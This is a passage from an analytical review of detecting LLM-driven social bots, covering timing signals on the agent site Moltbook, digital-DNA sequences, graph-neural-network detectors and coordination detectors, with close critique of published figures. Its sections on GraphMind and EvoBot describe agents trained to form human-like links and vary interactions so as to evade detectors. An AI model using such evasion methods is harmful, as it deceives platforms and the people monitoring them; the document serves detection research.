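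The result for RoBERTa has a similar problem. RoBERTa, an older language model, turned the text into numbers, which a neural network received together with the ten metadata features. The network's accuracy of 67.6% varied by about four points between runs, so it was hardly distinguishable from the baseline, and all four classifiers that had only the metadata were more accurate. The network therefore failed to use the useful metadata it was given, though Qiao and colleagues take the result as a sign of how good the disguise is.

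The method also averages RoBERTa's numbers over everything an account wrote. The average shows what the account usually writes about but largely hides how similar its posts are to each other, and that similarity stood out on Chirper.

Qiao and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo and three other language models the text of each account and asked them to judge whether the author was a bot. Most of the resulting accuracies equal a whole number divided by 291, the size of the test set, so the models probably judged those accounts. With five labelled examples, GPT-4-turbo classified about 206 of them correctly, 15 more than a rule that calls every account human. That lead is modest, and the researchers report no repeat runs, but it is hard to explain if the agents' text is indistinguishable from people's.

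Without any examples, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was only 39.2% and its F1 was 0.22. If about 100 of the 291 accounts were bots and the model gave a usable answer for each account, it flagged about 25 of the bots and 102 of the 191 humans, so humans were about twice as likely as bots to be flagged. One possible reason is that people in news forums often post bare headlines, which look mechanical once the researchers have removed the links. The two groups' writing did differ, but GPT-4-turbo relied on the wrong cues until it was given examples. Three graduate students who study social bots also found the task difficult when they judged 100 samples of each kind.

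The failures on fox8 and BotSim-24 are therefore of different kinds. Botometer had not been trained on any language-model bots, whereas the classifiers tested on BotSim-24 had been trained on hundreds, all written by the same model for the same operator. Those that used metadata could still find many of the remaining bots. Adding the network of comments raised the best accuracy to 89.9%, although the missing replies from humans probably account for some of the gain. A platform facing a new swarm would, like Botometer, start without labelled examples.

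### Newer models and harder tests

The bots in these tests ran on ChatGPT in 2023 and GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and the strongest judge was GPT-4-turbo. Newer models may be both more convincing writers and better judges, so neither 50.8% nor 70.8% is a reliable estimate of current performance. Some recent work on account classifiers still relies on much older bots. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) addresses detection in the era of language models but uses Cresci-2017 and TwiBot-20, which both predate ChatGPT.

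*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that random sampling inflates benchmark scores, and proposes harder tests. Researchers could choose human accounts that post as often as bots do, so that a classifier can't succeed just by flagging frequent posters. They could also train a detector on data from a past election and test it on current discussions, or train it on X and test it on another platform such as Mastodon. BotSim-24 uses a random split with none of these safeguards. To find out how well its metadata classifiers detect unfamiliar bots, researchers could rerun the simulation with a different language model and activity plan, then test the existing classifiers on the new accounts without retraining them.

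## Signals in timing and sequences of actions

A platform records the time and type of everything an account does, and an account classifier can use both without the text of the posts. Its inputs can include the gaps between actions, the hours when the account is active, how quickly the account replies, and the mix and order of its posts, replies and shares.

A common summary of the gaps between an account's posts is the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The coefficient is 0 for an account that posts exactly once an hour, about 1 for an account that is equally likely to post at any moment, and higher for an account that posts in bursts separated by long silences.

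### What decides when an agent acts

A language model does nothing until another program calls it, so the timing of an agent's actions depends largely on that program. Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides a large public record of this timing. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* that OpenClaw's scheduler wakes each agent at an adjustable interval and gives the model a checklist. The model then decides whether to post, comment or vote.

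Moltbook's operators also influence how often agents act, because the agents regularly download instructions from the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared activity before and after six changes to these instructions. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average number of actions that day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. When it later told agents not to post just because time had passed, daily posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616. The study had no control group, and only four days of data follow the later change. But the agents' tone and vocabulary stayed much the same throughout, which suggests that the instructions and the scheduler determine how often agents act, while the model determines their style.

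In a simulation, the researchers control the timing of agents' actions, as they do with BotSim's preset plans. In the largest OASIS run, an ordinary agent has a fixed 1% chance of being active at each step. That alone gives the gaps between its active steps a coefficient of variation of 0.995, whichever model runs the agent.

### Two readings of irregular gaps

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the coefficient to estimate which Moltbook agents acted on their own. A scheduler should produce regular gaps between posts, and a person who tells the agent to post should make them less regular. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced.

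Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular gaps in the opposite way. They examined 100 of the most active accounts, counting comments as well as posts, and 99 had coefficients well above 0.7. About 26% of the gaps were shorter than a second, which is too fast for a person, so they attribute the pattern to programs that submit actions in batches. Both interpretations could be right for their own data, but a detector can't use a high coefficient alone to distinguish a person from a batch program.

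Low coefficients are ambiguous too. An account with five posts has only four gaps between them. If it posted at random times, it would still have a 13% to 20% chance of a coefficient below 0.5, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. That chance shrinks as an account posts more, so some of the accounts that Li calls autonomous may have low coefficients only because they posted very little.

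Moltbook also changed its standard interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two-week sample. An agent that posted every time it woke, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would have a coefficient of 1.2. Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even though it followed the schedule exactly.

Li's main check uses a 44-hour outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits with attentive owners returning first, though it doesn't show that they were dictating posts. Over the first few days after the restart, the share of regular accounts rose to 47.9%, from 9.2% before the outage. Li attributes this rise to scheduled agents needing no manual set-up, which contradicts the statement that owners had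 to reconnect their agents by hand.

A common schedule is also hard to see in site-wide activity. *Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) tested whether 220,461 comments bunched at any point in a four-hour cycle. On a scale from 0 (no bunching) to 1 (all at the same point), the result was 0.03. Thousands of agents could each keep a strict four-hour timer and still produce this result if they had started at different times.

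### Speed of reply and time of day

Agents can answer faster than a person can type. Only 9.6% of the comments that Eziz studied received a direct reply, but half of those replies came within 4.55 seconds. The median was over 100 seconds in the technical and philosophical forums, so even agents often did not reply very fast. An operator could also hide this signal by adding a delay.

The time until a post's first comment is weaker evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a median of 55 seconds and attributed it to programs that are always watching. But if 1,000 agents each woke every 30 minutes at random moments, one would wake every 1.8 seconds on average, so a post could get a quick comment without any agent constantly watching. A detector would have to measure how fast each account responds.

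How quickly attention to a post fades doesn't help distinguish agents from humans either. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) reports that a ten-hour-old Moltbook post receives comments at about a tenth the rate of a one-hour-old post, a decay close to that on human platforms.

The lack of a nightly break for sleep may not reliably distinguish bots from people. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that all 20 of the most active Moltbook agents had uneven activity over the day, and several concentrated theirs within two to six hours, possibly because OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, which may be off at night. The statistical test also treats every action as independent, so a single large burst can make an account's day look uneven.

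Unusual hours of activity can expose accounts that people run. *Beyond Content* (2026) found that state-linked troll accounts on Reddit had sharper and more synchronised hours of activity than ordinary users, and different gaps between actions. *Impression Zombies* (2026) describes a class of harmful accounts whose posting peaks at 15:00, three hours later than that of general users. It interprets their consistent daily and weekly pattern as a sign of human involvement, but this is weak evidence because software can follow a daily rhythm just as consistently, as OASIS's agents do.

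### Digital DNA

The order of an account's actions can be informative even when their timing is not. In *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2016) turn each account's history into a string of letters called its digital DNA. In their Twitter version, A stands for an ordinary tweet, T for a reply and C for a retweet. They then look for accounts that share an unusually long substring, which is an unbroken sequence of letters.

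Take three made-up accounts with ten actions each:

| Account | Sequence |
|---|---|
| 1 | ACCTACCTAT |
| 2 | TACCTACCAA |
| 3 | CATTACATCT |

Accounts 1 and 2 share the seven-letter substring ACCTACC, while the longest substring that all three accounts share is TAC. The accounts have a similar mix of actions, so counting the letters would not single out any pair, but comparing their order singles out accounts 1 and 2.

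On real data, the program finds the longest substring that at least two accounts share, then at least three, and so on. The length shrinks as the group grows, and it drops sharply once the group has to include accounts that don't follow the common pattern. The program treats the accounts before the drop as suspects. In the example, the drop comes between two accounts and three. According to *Social Fingerprinting* (2017), a later paper on the method, the computing time grows in proportion to the total length of the strings, so the method can handle large collections.

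Cresci and colleagues tested the method on 991 bots that had retweeted a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election, mixed with a similar number of people. It caught 963 bots and wrongly flagged 18 people, for an F1 of 0.977. An older detector caught 17% of the same bots. In a second test, with 464 bots that advertised Amazon products, the method caught 398 and flagged nobody by mistake.

A group of 400 of the Rome bots shared a sequence of 774 consecutive actions, which is far too long to be a coincidence. Two random strings of 3,200 letters, the longest Twitter history available, would typically share a sequence of about 15. However, when Cresci and colleagues used the letters to encode what each tweet contained, such as a link or a hashtag, the Amazon bots no longer stood out from people.

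Agents that choose each action after reading different feeds should have much shorter sequences of actions in common. A shared checklist could restore some of the repetition by making them act in the same order.

### Combining sequences with profiles and text

*TRACE-Bot*, from April 2026, uses the order of actions as one part of a larger account classifier. It combines three kinds of data:

- **Profile:** the account's name, biography and location, along with its creation date, follower counts and settings.
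- **Behaviour:** a string of original posts, retweets and replies, which a standard compression program shortens. The classifier receives the compressed length and the ratio of compressed to original size. Repetitive strings shrink more. The gaps between actions play no part.
- **Posts:** scores from two detectors of machine-written text, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR, which the program summarises by their average, spread and extremes.

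GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, turns the profile's text into numbers. The system uses the posts only through the detectors' scores. A neural network processes the other data, and a final network combines the two results and labels the account.

The researchers compared this classifier with 11 others on the fox8 bots and on BotSim-24:

| Detector | Main evidence | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
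|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed Digital DNA | order of actions | 82.0% | 53.0% |
| BotRuler | hand-written rules | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Arin and Kutlu's network | sequences of behaviour | 96.3% | 81.5% |
| Mou and Lee's network | hand-made and learned features | 96.2% | 63.0% |
| BotRGCN, best of three versions | links between accounts | 97.4% | 69.2% |
| BotMoE | metadata, text and links | 93.2% | 66.3% |
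| UnDBot | network structure | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| SEBot | network structure | 93.4% | 60.0% |
| CACL | links and communities | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| BotDGT | changes in the network | 55.8% | 84.2% |
| LMBot | text, with knowledge from links | 89.7% | 48.5% |
| *TRACE-Bot* | profile, behaviour and posts | 98.5% | 97.5% |

The version of Digital DNA in this comparison compresses each account's string instead of searching for substrings that a group shares, so its 53.0% on BotSim-24 is weak evidence of how the group method would perform. The new classifier correctly labels only two more accounts than CACL on each dataset.

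### How much behaviour adds

The researchers also retrained their classifier with some of the data missing, a procedure called ablation.

| Data it received | Accuracy on fox8 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Behaviour only | 88.2% | 55.0% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Posts and behaviour | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Profile and behaviour | 98.0% | 98.5% |
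| Profile and posts | 97.4% | 94.2% |

On fox8, adding behaviour to the post scores raises accuracy by about 10 points. On BotSim-24 it lowers accuracy by about one point, or five accounts out of 400. Part of the reason may be that the Reddit simulation has no reposts, so its strings can contain only two of the three symbols.

Adding behaviour to the profile does not improve the classifier's accuracy on either dataset. The profile alone equals the full system on fox8 and beats it on BotSim-24, so the headline accuracies are poor evidence that combining all three helps. In another ablation on fox8, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 91.9% when the researchers removed what they call the behavioural channel. But that channel also includes follower counts and the text detectors' scores, so the drop overstates what behaviour contributes.

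The ablations don't identify which profile fields matter. fox8's human accounts come from older datasets, so an account's creation date could reveal which collection it belongs to. In BotSim-24, the best metadata classifier that Qiao and colleagues trained reached only 77.5% using ten numerical features. Much of the jump to 99% may come from the names and biographies that GPT-2 reads. If so, bots with better-written profiles might escape detection.

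### Unfamiliar bots and a balanced test

*TRACE-Bot* did not test its detector on bots from a language model absent from the training data. The researchers trained and tested separately on each dataset, so the test bots always came from the same source as the training bots. When they reduced the number of labelled examples to a tenth of the usual training accounts on fox8, the F1 was still 0.895, which would be useful to a platform that had identified only part of a network.

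The researchers say they kept BotSim-24's original proportions of bots and humans in the test set, but their results fit an even split. The published precision, recall and accuracy exactly match a test set of 200 bots and 200 humans, with 199 bots caught and nine humans wrongly flagged. BotRuler and UnDBot, which flagged almost every account, had a precision of 50%, as they would if half the accounts were bots.

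If only 1% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of about 18% on accounts like BotSim-24's and 36% on accounts like fox8's. The BotSim-24 estimate may be too low, because the paper's description of the dataset lists 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of the real numbers. If the researchers also swapped the labels in the experiment, the classifier caught 191 of the 200 bots and wrongly flagged one human, and its precision with 1% bots would be about 66%.

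## Signals in the network of follows and replies

An operator can write an account's profile and set its schedule, but has less control over its place in a social network, which depends partly on other people. Getting a thousand strangers to follow an account, for example, is harder than having the account follow them. Most detectors that use network evidence are graph neural networks, which classify an account by combining its own features with those of the accounts it is linked to by follows, replies or other recorded contact.

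### How a graph neural network scores an account

*BotRGCN* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2021) describes a Twitter detector that later studies often use for comparison. The detector first turns each account into a row of numbers, using the account's description, tweets, counts such as the number of followers, and yes/no settings such as whether Twitter had verified it. It then updates each row by mixing in the rows of the account's neighbours. After two rounds, an account's row also reflects its neighbours' neighbours. A final step turns the row into a probability that the account is a bot.

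Here is one round for an invented network of four accounts. To keep the arithmetic short, each account has a single number from 0 to 1 that measures how formulaic its profile looks.

| Account | Own number | Link to A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | |
| B | 0.1 | A follows B |
| C | 0.2 | A follows C |
| D | 0.9 | D follows A |

A simple graph neural network treats all links alike. If it gives equal weight to A's own number and the average of its neighbours, A's new number is

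0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 = 0.4,

so the network has added nothing. BotRGCN instead averages the accounts that A follows separately from the accounts that follow A, and gives each average its own weight:

new number = w₁ × own number + w₂ × average of accounts it follows + w₃ × average of its followers

The program learns the weights from labelled accounts. Suppose it has learned that followers reveal more than follows, and has settled on weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.6. A's new number is then

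0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.755.

If the links run the other way, so that B and C follow A and A follows D, the simple network still gives 0.4, but the one with separate averages gives 0.38. The network with separate averages can therefore distinguish an account with a suspicious follower from an account that follows a suspicious one. The real detector uses a long row of numbers in place of each number and a table of numbers in place of each weight, but the calculation has the same form.

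Averaging neighbours' features works even if nobody has labelled those neighbours, but it can hide a bot that has links to many ordinary people, because their features dilute its own. *SAHG* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore processes an account's own features separately from those of its neighbourhood and combines the two only in the final decision.

### Results on BotSim-24

Qiao and colleagues tested five graph neural networks on BotSim-24, which has three types of comment link. GCN and GAT ignore link type. GCN uses a fixed average of the neighbours, while GAT learns how much each neighbour should count. BotRGCN, S-HGN and RGT all use link type. S-HGN includes it when weighting each neighbour, and RGT weights the neighbours within each type before combining the types. *Heterogeneity-aware Twitter Bot Detection with Relational Graph Transformers* (2021), which introduced RGT, found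 on Twitter data that using follower and following links together worked better than any reduced version of the network.

| Detector | Distinguishes types of link | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | yes | 89.9% | 0.867 |
| S-HGN | yes | 87.7% | 0.831 |
| RGT | yes | 82.3% | 0.764 |
| GAT | no | 80.3% | 0.731 |
| GCN | no | 72.7% | 0.505 |

Four of the five network-based detectors beat AdaBoost, the best metadata classifier, which reached 77.5%. The fifth, GCN, did worse, so adding network data doesn't always improve detection. Its low F1 suggests it missed most of the bots.

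All three detectors that distinguish types of link were more accurate than the two that don't. However, RGT classified only about six more accounts correctly than GAT in a test set of 291, and both detectors' results varied by about that much between runs. The evidence for using link types therefore comes mainly from BotRGCN and S-HGN, which also differ from each other by only about six accounts.

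Qiao and colleagues offer two explanations for the good results. One is that language models can't yet imitate the complexity of human relationships. The other, which has better support, is that the recorded humans never reply to a bot.

### Why missing replies help a detector

In BotSim-24, each link runs from the account that comments to the account that receives the comment. If a detector averages the features of everyone who has commented on an account, the average for a bot includes only other bots' features, while the average for a human can include those of both humans and bots.

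A slight average difference between bots and humans can be much easier to detect in a dozen bots together than in one. A detector that averages over an account's commenters gets this advantage for every bot that has received comments, however well that bot disguises itself.

To check whether the one-way links were responsible, Qiao and colleagues reversed the direction of a randomly chosen share of all links and tested BotRGCN and S-HGN on the altered network. Detection worsened until about half the links were reversed, then recovered as more were reversed.

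If the detectors rely heavily on the direction of links, they should do worst when about half the links have been reversed, then recover as more are reversed, even though the network is becoming less like the original. In the original network, every link between a bot and a human runs from the bot to the human. After a complete reversal, every such link runs from the human to the bot, which separates the two groups just as well. When half the links have been reversed, the direction of any given link is random and reveals nothing about which account is the bot.

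The experiment is less useful for estimating how the detectors would perform on a real platform. Qiao and colleagues chose some of the shares of links they reversed to match real Twitter data. One was 14.7%, the share of links in TwiBot-20 that run from humans to bots. But reversing 14.7% of the links in BotSim-24 makes far fewer than 14.7% run from humans to bots, because a reversed link between two humans or two bots stays within its group. If a quarter of the original links run from bots to humans, only about 3.7% of all links would run from humans to bots after the reversal.

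A reversed link also joins two accounts because the bot chose to comment on the human, so it can't reproduce how real people choose which bots to answer. People probably answer interesting bots more often.

### How much of the gain is an artefact

Qiao and colleagues ran the same detectors on several collections of real Twitter accounts, including the three in which they counted links from humans to bots, which allows a rough comparison. The last column of the table shows how much lower the best network detector's error rate was than the best metadata classifier's.

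| Dataset | Links from humans to bots | Best metadata accuracy | Best network accuracy | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotSim-24 | 0% | 77.5% | 89.9% | 55% |
| Cresci-15 | 0% | 97.0% | 98.6% | 53% |
| MGTAB-22 | 2.4% | 90.1% | 92.1% | 20% |
| TwiBot-20 | 14.7% | 85.7% | 86.9% | 8% |

The network helps detection most in datasets where humans never link to bots and least in those where they often do. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, though, and the improvement on Cresci-15 is only about nine accounts. The network detectors also use text, which may explain part of their lead. The TwiBot-20 sample has only 2,133 links for 2,907 accounts, so detectors have little network to learn from.

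MGTAB-22 is a better comparison because its sample has 47,907 links, close to BotSim-24's 46,518. If the network also reduced errors by a fifth on BotSim-24, the best accuracy would be about 82%, and roughly 8 of the 12 points that BotRGCN gains over AdaBoost would come from the missing replies. The true figure could easily be higher or lower, since the two datasets differ in many other ways, including their bots and types of link.

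The lack of links from humans to bots does not seem to be entirely an artefact, because Cresci-15 consists of real accounts and has no such links in the sample either. Its bots include fake followers, which people have little reason to follow. One-way links may be a good sign of this kind of bot, but they should be a much weaker sign of a language-model agent that people find worth answering.

Earlier research on Twitter also gives some support to network detectors. *TwiBot-22* compared 35 detectors and found that the five best on both TwiBot-20 and the newer dataset all used networks. It reports that they beat the average detector by 13.8% and 8.2% respectively, but that average includes some very weak methods. In Feng and colleagues' original test on TwiBot-20, BotRGCN reached 84.6%, compared with 81.9% for a random forest that used only a few items of metadata.

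### The same dataset with different networks

*TRACE-Bot* reports much lower accuracy for the network detector BotRGCN on BotSim-24 than the 89.9% reported by Qiao and colleagues. It tested three versions of BotRGCN that use different kinds of data, and their accuracies were 56.8%, 65.5% and 69.2%. The most accurate version caught nearly every bot but also flagged about 62% of the humans, on a test set with equal numbers of each.

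BotRGCN's F1 was also high in Qiao and colleagues' test, so the different proportions of bots in the two studies can't explain its 20-point gap. Its performance seems to depend heavily on how researchers prepare the features and links, so the 89.9% may not hold even for this dataset if they are prepared differently.

Lu and colleagues don't use the comment links. They describe BotSim-24 as having no real social links, although Qiao and colleagues count 46,518 links between its accounts. Lu and colleagues instead link each account to those with the most similar features, and use this artificial network for every network detector they test. They do the same for fox8.

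Such a network can still improve classification, because averaging over similar accounts reduces noise. But it contains no information about who replied to whom. BotRGCN's score in Lu and colleagues' comparison therefore measures something different from its score in the original study, even though the detector and the dataset have the same names.

### Changing the bots' links

Researchers often argue that networks will remain useful for detecting bots as text becomes easier to fake. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, tested this on benchmarks of real accounts by replacing the text of selected bots with matching text from humans. Their text classifier then performed much worse, while their network classifier stayed stable.

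This is a good test of the text classifier but a weak test of the network evidence, which was unlikely to change much because the replacement left every link in place. An operator who can use a language model to write better posts can also use it to choose better links.

Bu and colleagues built agents that do this, in a system called GraphMind. They first examined the networks that earlier simulated bots had formed, including those from OASIS, BotSim and EvoBot, a project that trains bots against a detector. Most bots in these networks were isolated, and under 2% of account pairs were reachable, meaning that a chain of links leads from one account to the other.

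In a botnet of 1,000 accounts, a share that low means that at most about 140 accounts can all reach each other. Human networks are much more connected. On Facebook, about 92% of pairs of users are within five steps of each other, and the average distance is 4.7 steps.

When a bot is isolated, a graph neural network has no neighbours to average, and the detector can learn to treat isolation as suspicious. On a real platform, such a detector would also flag people who have just joined or who read without interacting.

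The 2% figure for BotSim-24 needs some caution. Bu and colleagues describe the links they measured as follow relationships, which BotSim-24 doesn't have. Its comment network has 16 links per account, and networks with that many links per account usually connect most of their members. The 2% probably covers only part of that network, perhaps the links among bots.

### What happened when bots formed human-like links

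Bu and colleagues trained language models on examples of whom real Twitter users follow and how they interact with closer and more distant contacts. The resulting 1,000 agents formed a network much more like a human one, in which 90% of pairs were within six steps of each other, at an average distance of 4.77.

To find out what the training did to detection, the researchers removed parts of it and tested three detectors on each version of the botnet. These are the accuracies for the smaller of two language models:

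| Detector | Neither kind of training | Trained to form links | Trained to form links and vary interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotRGCN | 87.5% | 79.8% | 72.4% |
| S-HGN | 86.4% | 78.9% | 70.7% |
| RGT | 88.1% | 80.5% | 73.5% |

Detection accuracy fell by 7 to 8 points when the bots learned to form links, and by another 7 to 8 when they learned to vary their interactions. With a larger language model, BotRGCN's accuracy fell from 86.2% to 70.5%.

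The second drop shows that the detectors relied on how accounts interacted as well as on who was linked to whom. Without training on interactions, the agents repeated a few actions, such as commenting, with all their neighbours, whereas people usually treat close friends differently from strangers. A detector that distinguishes types of link can pick up this uniformity even when the bots have plausible contacts.

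It is hard to tell how well BotRGCN could still detect the bots at its final accuracy of 72.4%. The dataset has 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans, but the published scores don't fit a test with equal numbers of each. RGT's accuracy on the untrained agents was 88.1% and its F1 was 0.81, whereas an even split would put the F1 at about 0.86 or higher. The scores are possible only if the larger group made up at least 63% of the test. A rule that always chose that group would then be at least 63% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing on an even split, and BotRGCN's final accuracy would be at most about 10 points higher than the rule's.

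### Problems in GraphMind's main table

Bu and colleagues also compare their bots with those from other projects in a larger table. They state that the detectors were trained on TwiBot-22 and then classified accounts from each simulation, which would be a fair test of how well fixed detectors handle new bots.

The BotSim-24 results in that table can't come from such a test. All ten accuracies and all ten F1 scores are identical to those published by Qiao and colleagues, who trained their detectors on BotSim-24 itself. A detector trained on some of BotSim's bots should recognise the others more easily than one trained only on Twitter accounts. If the GraphMind results do come from detectors trained on TwiBot-22, the comparison makes GraphMind's bots look better at evasion than they are.

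Some numbers in the EvoBot and GraphMind results may have been copied into the wrong row. For the four metadata classifiers, seven of the eight EvoBot scores match GraphMind's to the last decimal, and the eighth differs by one digit (75.7% against 72.7%). Two separate sets of bots are very unlikely to produce this by chance. GAT's accuracy and F1 for EvoBot also appear, unchanged, in the results for GraphMind's larger model.

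These errors affect one of the study's main claims and make at least its comparison with BotSim unsound. The claim is that GraphMind reduces GCN's accuracy to 61.9%, compared with 72.7% for BotSim and 80.5% for OASIS.

The test with parts of the training removed is safer to rely on, because it compares versions of the same botnet within one study and doesn't depend on the borrowed results. It still doesn't show whether the detectors had been trained on any GraphMind bots. If they hadn't, retraining them on such bots might recover some of the 15 points that BotRGCN lost.

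### Links between the bots and everyone else

GraphMind's human accounts come from TwiBot-20, so they had no contact with the bots. They probably also have few links to each other, since Qiao and colleagues' sample from TwiBot-20 had less than one link per account. If so, nearly all of the 41,375 links among GraphMind's 2,000 accounts must be between bots.

This reverses the usual pattern, since the bots have many contacts and the humans are isolated. A detector trained on this dataset could learn to treat many links as a sign of automation, and would then flag sociable people on a real platform. A detector trained elsewhere to distrust isolated accounts would make mistakes here that it wouldn't make on a complete network. The human accounts were presumably the same in each version of the botnet, so they don't explain why accuracy fell, but they may have affected how far it fell.

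Bu and colleagues suggest looking at the boundary between a botnet and the rest of the network. An operator controls every link among the bots and can make those links look natural, but the group may still have few connections to anyone outside it. They can't test this idea with their own data, which contains no people who could have followed or ignored the bots. A test would need to measure how many people outside the group follow or answer its members, compared with other accounts of similar age and activity. Links that the bots create themselves would not be enough, since a bot can follow as many strangers as the platform allows.

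## Coordination detectors against planted campaigns

An operator can give every account a plausible profile and well-chosen contacts, but the accounts still have to promote the same message. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* explains why this exposes campaigns that people run by hand. Hired staff have no personal commitment to the cause, so many put little effort into making their accounts differ, and few campaigns can afford to make them try harder. A language model can vary the accounts at almost no cost. Researchers plant campaigns with known members to measure how much similarity remains for a coordination detector to use.

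### Building a coordination network

The procedure that Pacheco and colleagues set out, which links accounts that share unusual traces, starts with a guess about what an operator is doing. In one case study, they looked for accounts that jointly promoted messages about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns attacked during the Syrian civil war. They proceeded as follows:

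1. They chose retweets as the behaviour to compare.
2. They dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets, since two short lists can overlap by chance.
3. They linked each account to the messages it had retweeted and gave popular messages less weight.
4. They linked the accounts to each other, using the cosine similarity of their weighted lists as the strength of each link.
5. They kept the strongest 0.5% of these links.
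6. They treated every set of accounts that the remaining links connected, directly or through other accounts, as a suspected group.

The resulting groups included one that retweeted messages in favour of the White Helmets and another that retweeted messages against them.

The weighting in step 3 has a large effect on the similarity between accounts. A common version multiplies the number of times an account shared a message by ln(N/m), where N is the number of accounts and m is the number that shared the message. In a collection of 1,000 accounts, a message that 500 of them retweeted gets a weight of 0.69, and one that five retweeted gets 5.30. If two accounts each retweeted one popular and one rare message, their similarity is 0.02 when they have only the popular one in common and 0.98 when they have only the rare one in common. Without the weighting, it would be 0.5 in both cases.

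The same procedure works for other behaviours:

| Behaviour | Minimum activity | Links kept | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the same handle | ten records of the account | all | 7,879 accounts that shared handles |
| Posting the same images | five tweets with images | strongest 1% | 315 accounts for or against the Hong Kong protests |
| Using the same hashtags in the same order | five tweets and five hashtags in a day | all | 1,809 accounts around the 2018 US midterm elections |
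| Retweeting the same messages | ten retweets | strongest 0.5% | groups for and against the White Helmets |
| Posting in the same half-hours | eight tweets | strongest 0.5% | groups promoting cryptocurrencies |

Other tools differ mainly in which behaviours they compare and how close together in time the actions must be. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes a toolkit that also links accounts for posting similar text or replying to the same tweet. It mentions an earlier study of the White Helmets that linked accounts only if they retweeted a message within ten seconds of its appearance.

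A cut-off that keeps a fixed percentage of links, such as the strongest 0.5%, will return links from any collection of accounts, including one with no campaign in it, so the cut-off alone can't establish that anyone coordinated. For future work, Pacheco and colleagues suggest randomly shuffling the links between accounts and messages many times to see how often chance produces an equally strong link between two accounts. Their own safeguards were strict cut-offs and manual checks.

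They also foresaw that a language model could paraphrase a campaign's messages, so they chose hashtag sequences, because a paraphrase aimed at the same audience would probably keep the hashtags. On one day, the largest group they found this way had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were certainly coordinated, but their owners may simply have supported gun control and let the app post for them.

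For similar reasons, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the similar accounts in its data on the 2019 British election only as coordinated. Pacheco and colleagues could compare bot scores in three case studies, and in two of them most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

Without ground truth, Pacheco and colleagues could estimate precision by inspecting the accounts they flagged, but they couldn't count the coordinated accounts they missed. One alternative is to test detectors on campaigns that a platform has already removed, alongside similar accounts for comparison. Di Marco and colleagues do this with comparison accounts that had used the same hashtags at about the same time. Campaign members make up 140 of 275 accounts in one of their networks, a Spanish one, but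 only 7 of 10,141 in a Russian one, at the other extreme. The same detector would have very different precision on the two. Like any takedown list, the collection omits campaign members that the platform failed to catch.

### Correcting for busy channels

Antonakaki and Ioannidis used five coordination detectors to score the channels of their planted Telegram campaigns, along with up to 195 real channels. Each detector counts how many posts in one channel match posts in another by some criterion. For two channels i and j, the weight of the link is

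w = c / √(nᵢ × nⱼ),

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts in the two channels.

The division is necessary because news channels that cover the same events inevitably publish many similar posts. When the researchers tried plain counts, large real channels ranked above the campaign. Here is an illustration with one pair of campaign channels and one pair of busy news channels:

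| Pair | Matching posts | Posts in each channel | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign channels | 56 | 196 | 0.29 |
| News channels | 300 | 5,000 | 0.06 |

A plain count makes the news channels look more than five times as suspicious as the campaign channels. The weight reverses that order because the campaign channels share 29% of their output and the news channels only 6%.

The campaign figures in the illustration are calculated for a loud campaign, in which each channel publishes 14 posts a day for two weeks and four of each day's posts push the message. Each channel therefore publishes 196 posts, 56 of which push the message. If each of those 56 matches its counterpart in another channel and no other posts match, the link between the two channels has a weight of 56/196, or 0.29. A channel's final score is the sum of its five strongest links, so a member of a ten-channel campaign would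 score about 1.43.

Adding up only five links keeps a channel from looking suspicious just because it has a little in common with a hundred others. But in a campaign of five channels, each member has only four partners, so at least one of its five links must be to an outside channel.

### What the five detectors found

The detectors use these criteria for a match:

- **Identical text:** two channels publish the same text within an hour. The detector ignores Telegram's own forwards, which openly name their source.
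- **Shared link:** two channels publish the same web address within an hour.
- **Synchrony:** two channels post in the same two-minute intervals more often than their levels of activity would predict.
- **Similar wording:** two posts within six hours of each other have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, based on their single words and pairs of adjacent words, with rare ones counting for more.
- **Similar meaning:** two posts within six hours of each other have embeddings with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The embedding model handles both English and Russian, so it can match a post with its translation.

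The researchers generated each of the 20 versions of the campaign three times, each time with new text and different real channels as models for the invented ones. This table gives the average AUC for selected ten-channel campaigns. All but the last two posted the message four times a day.

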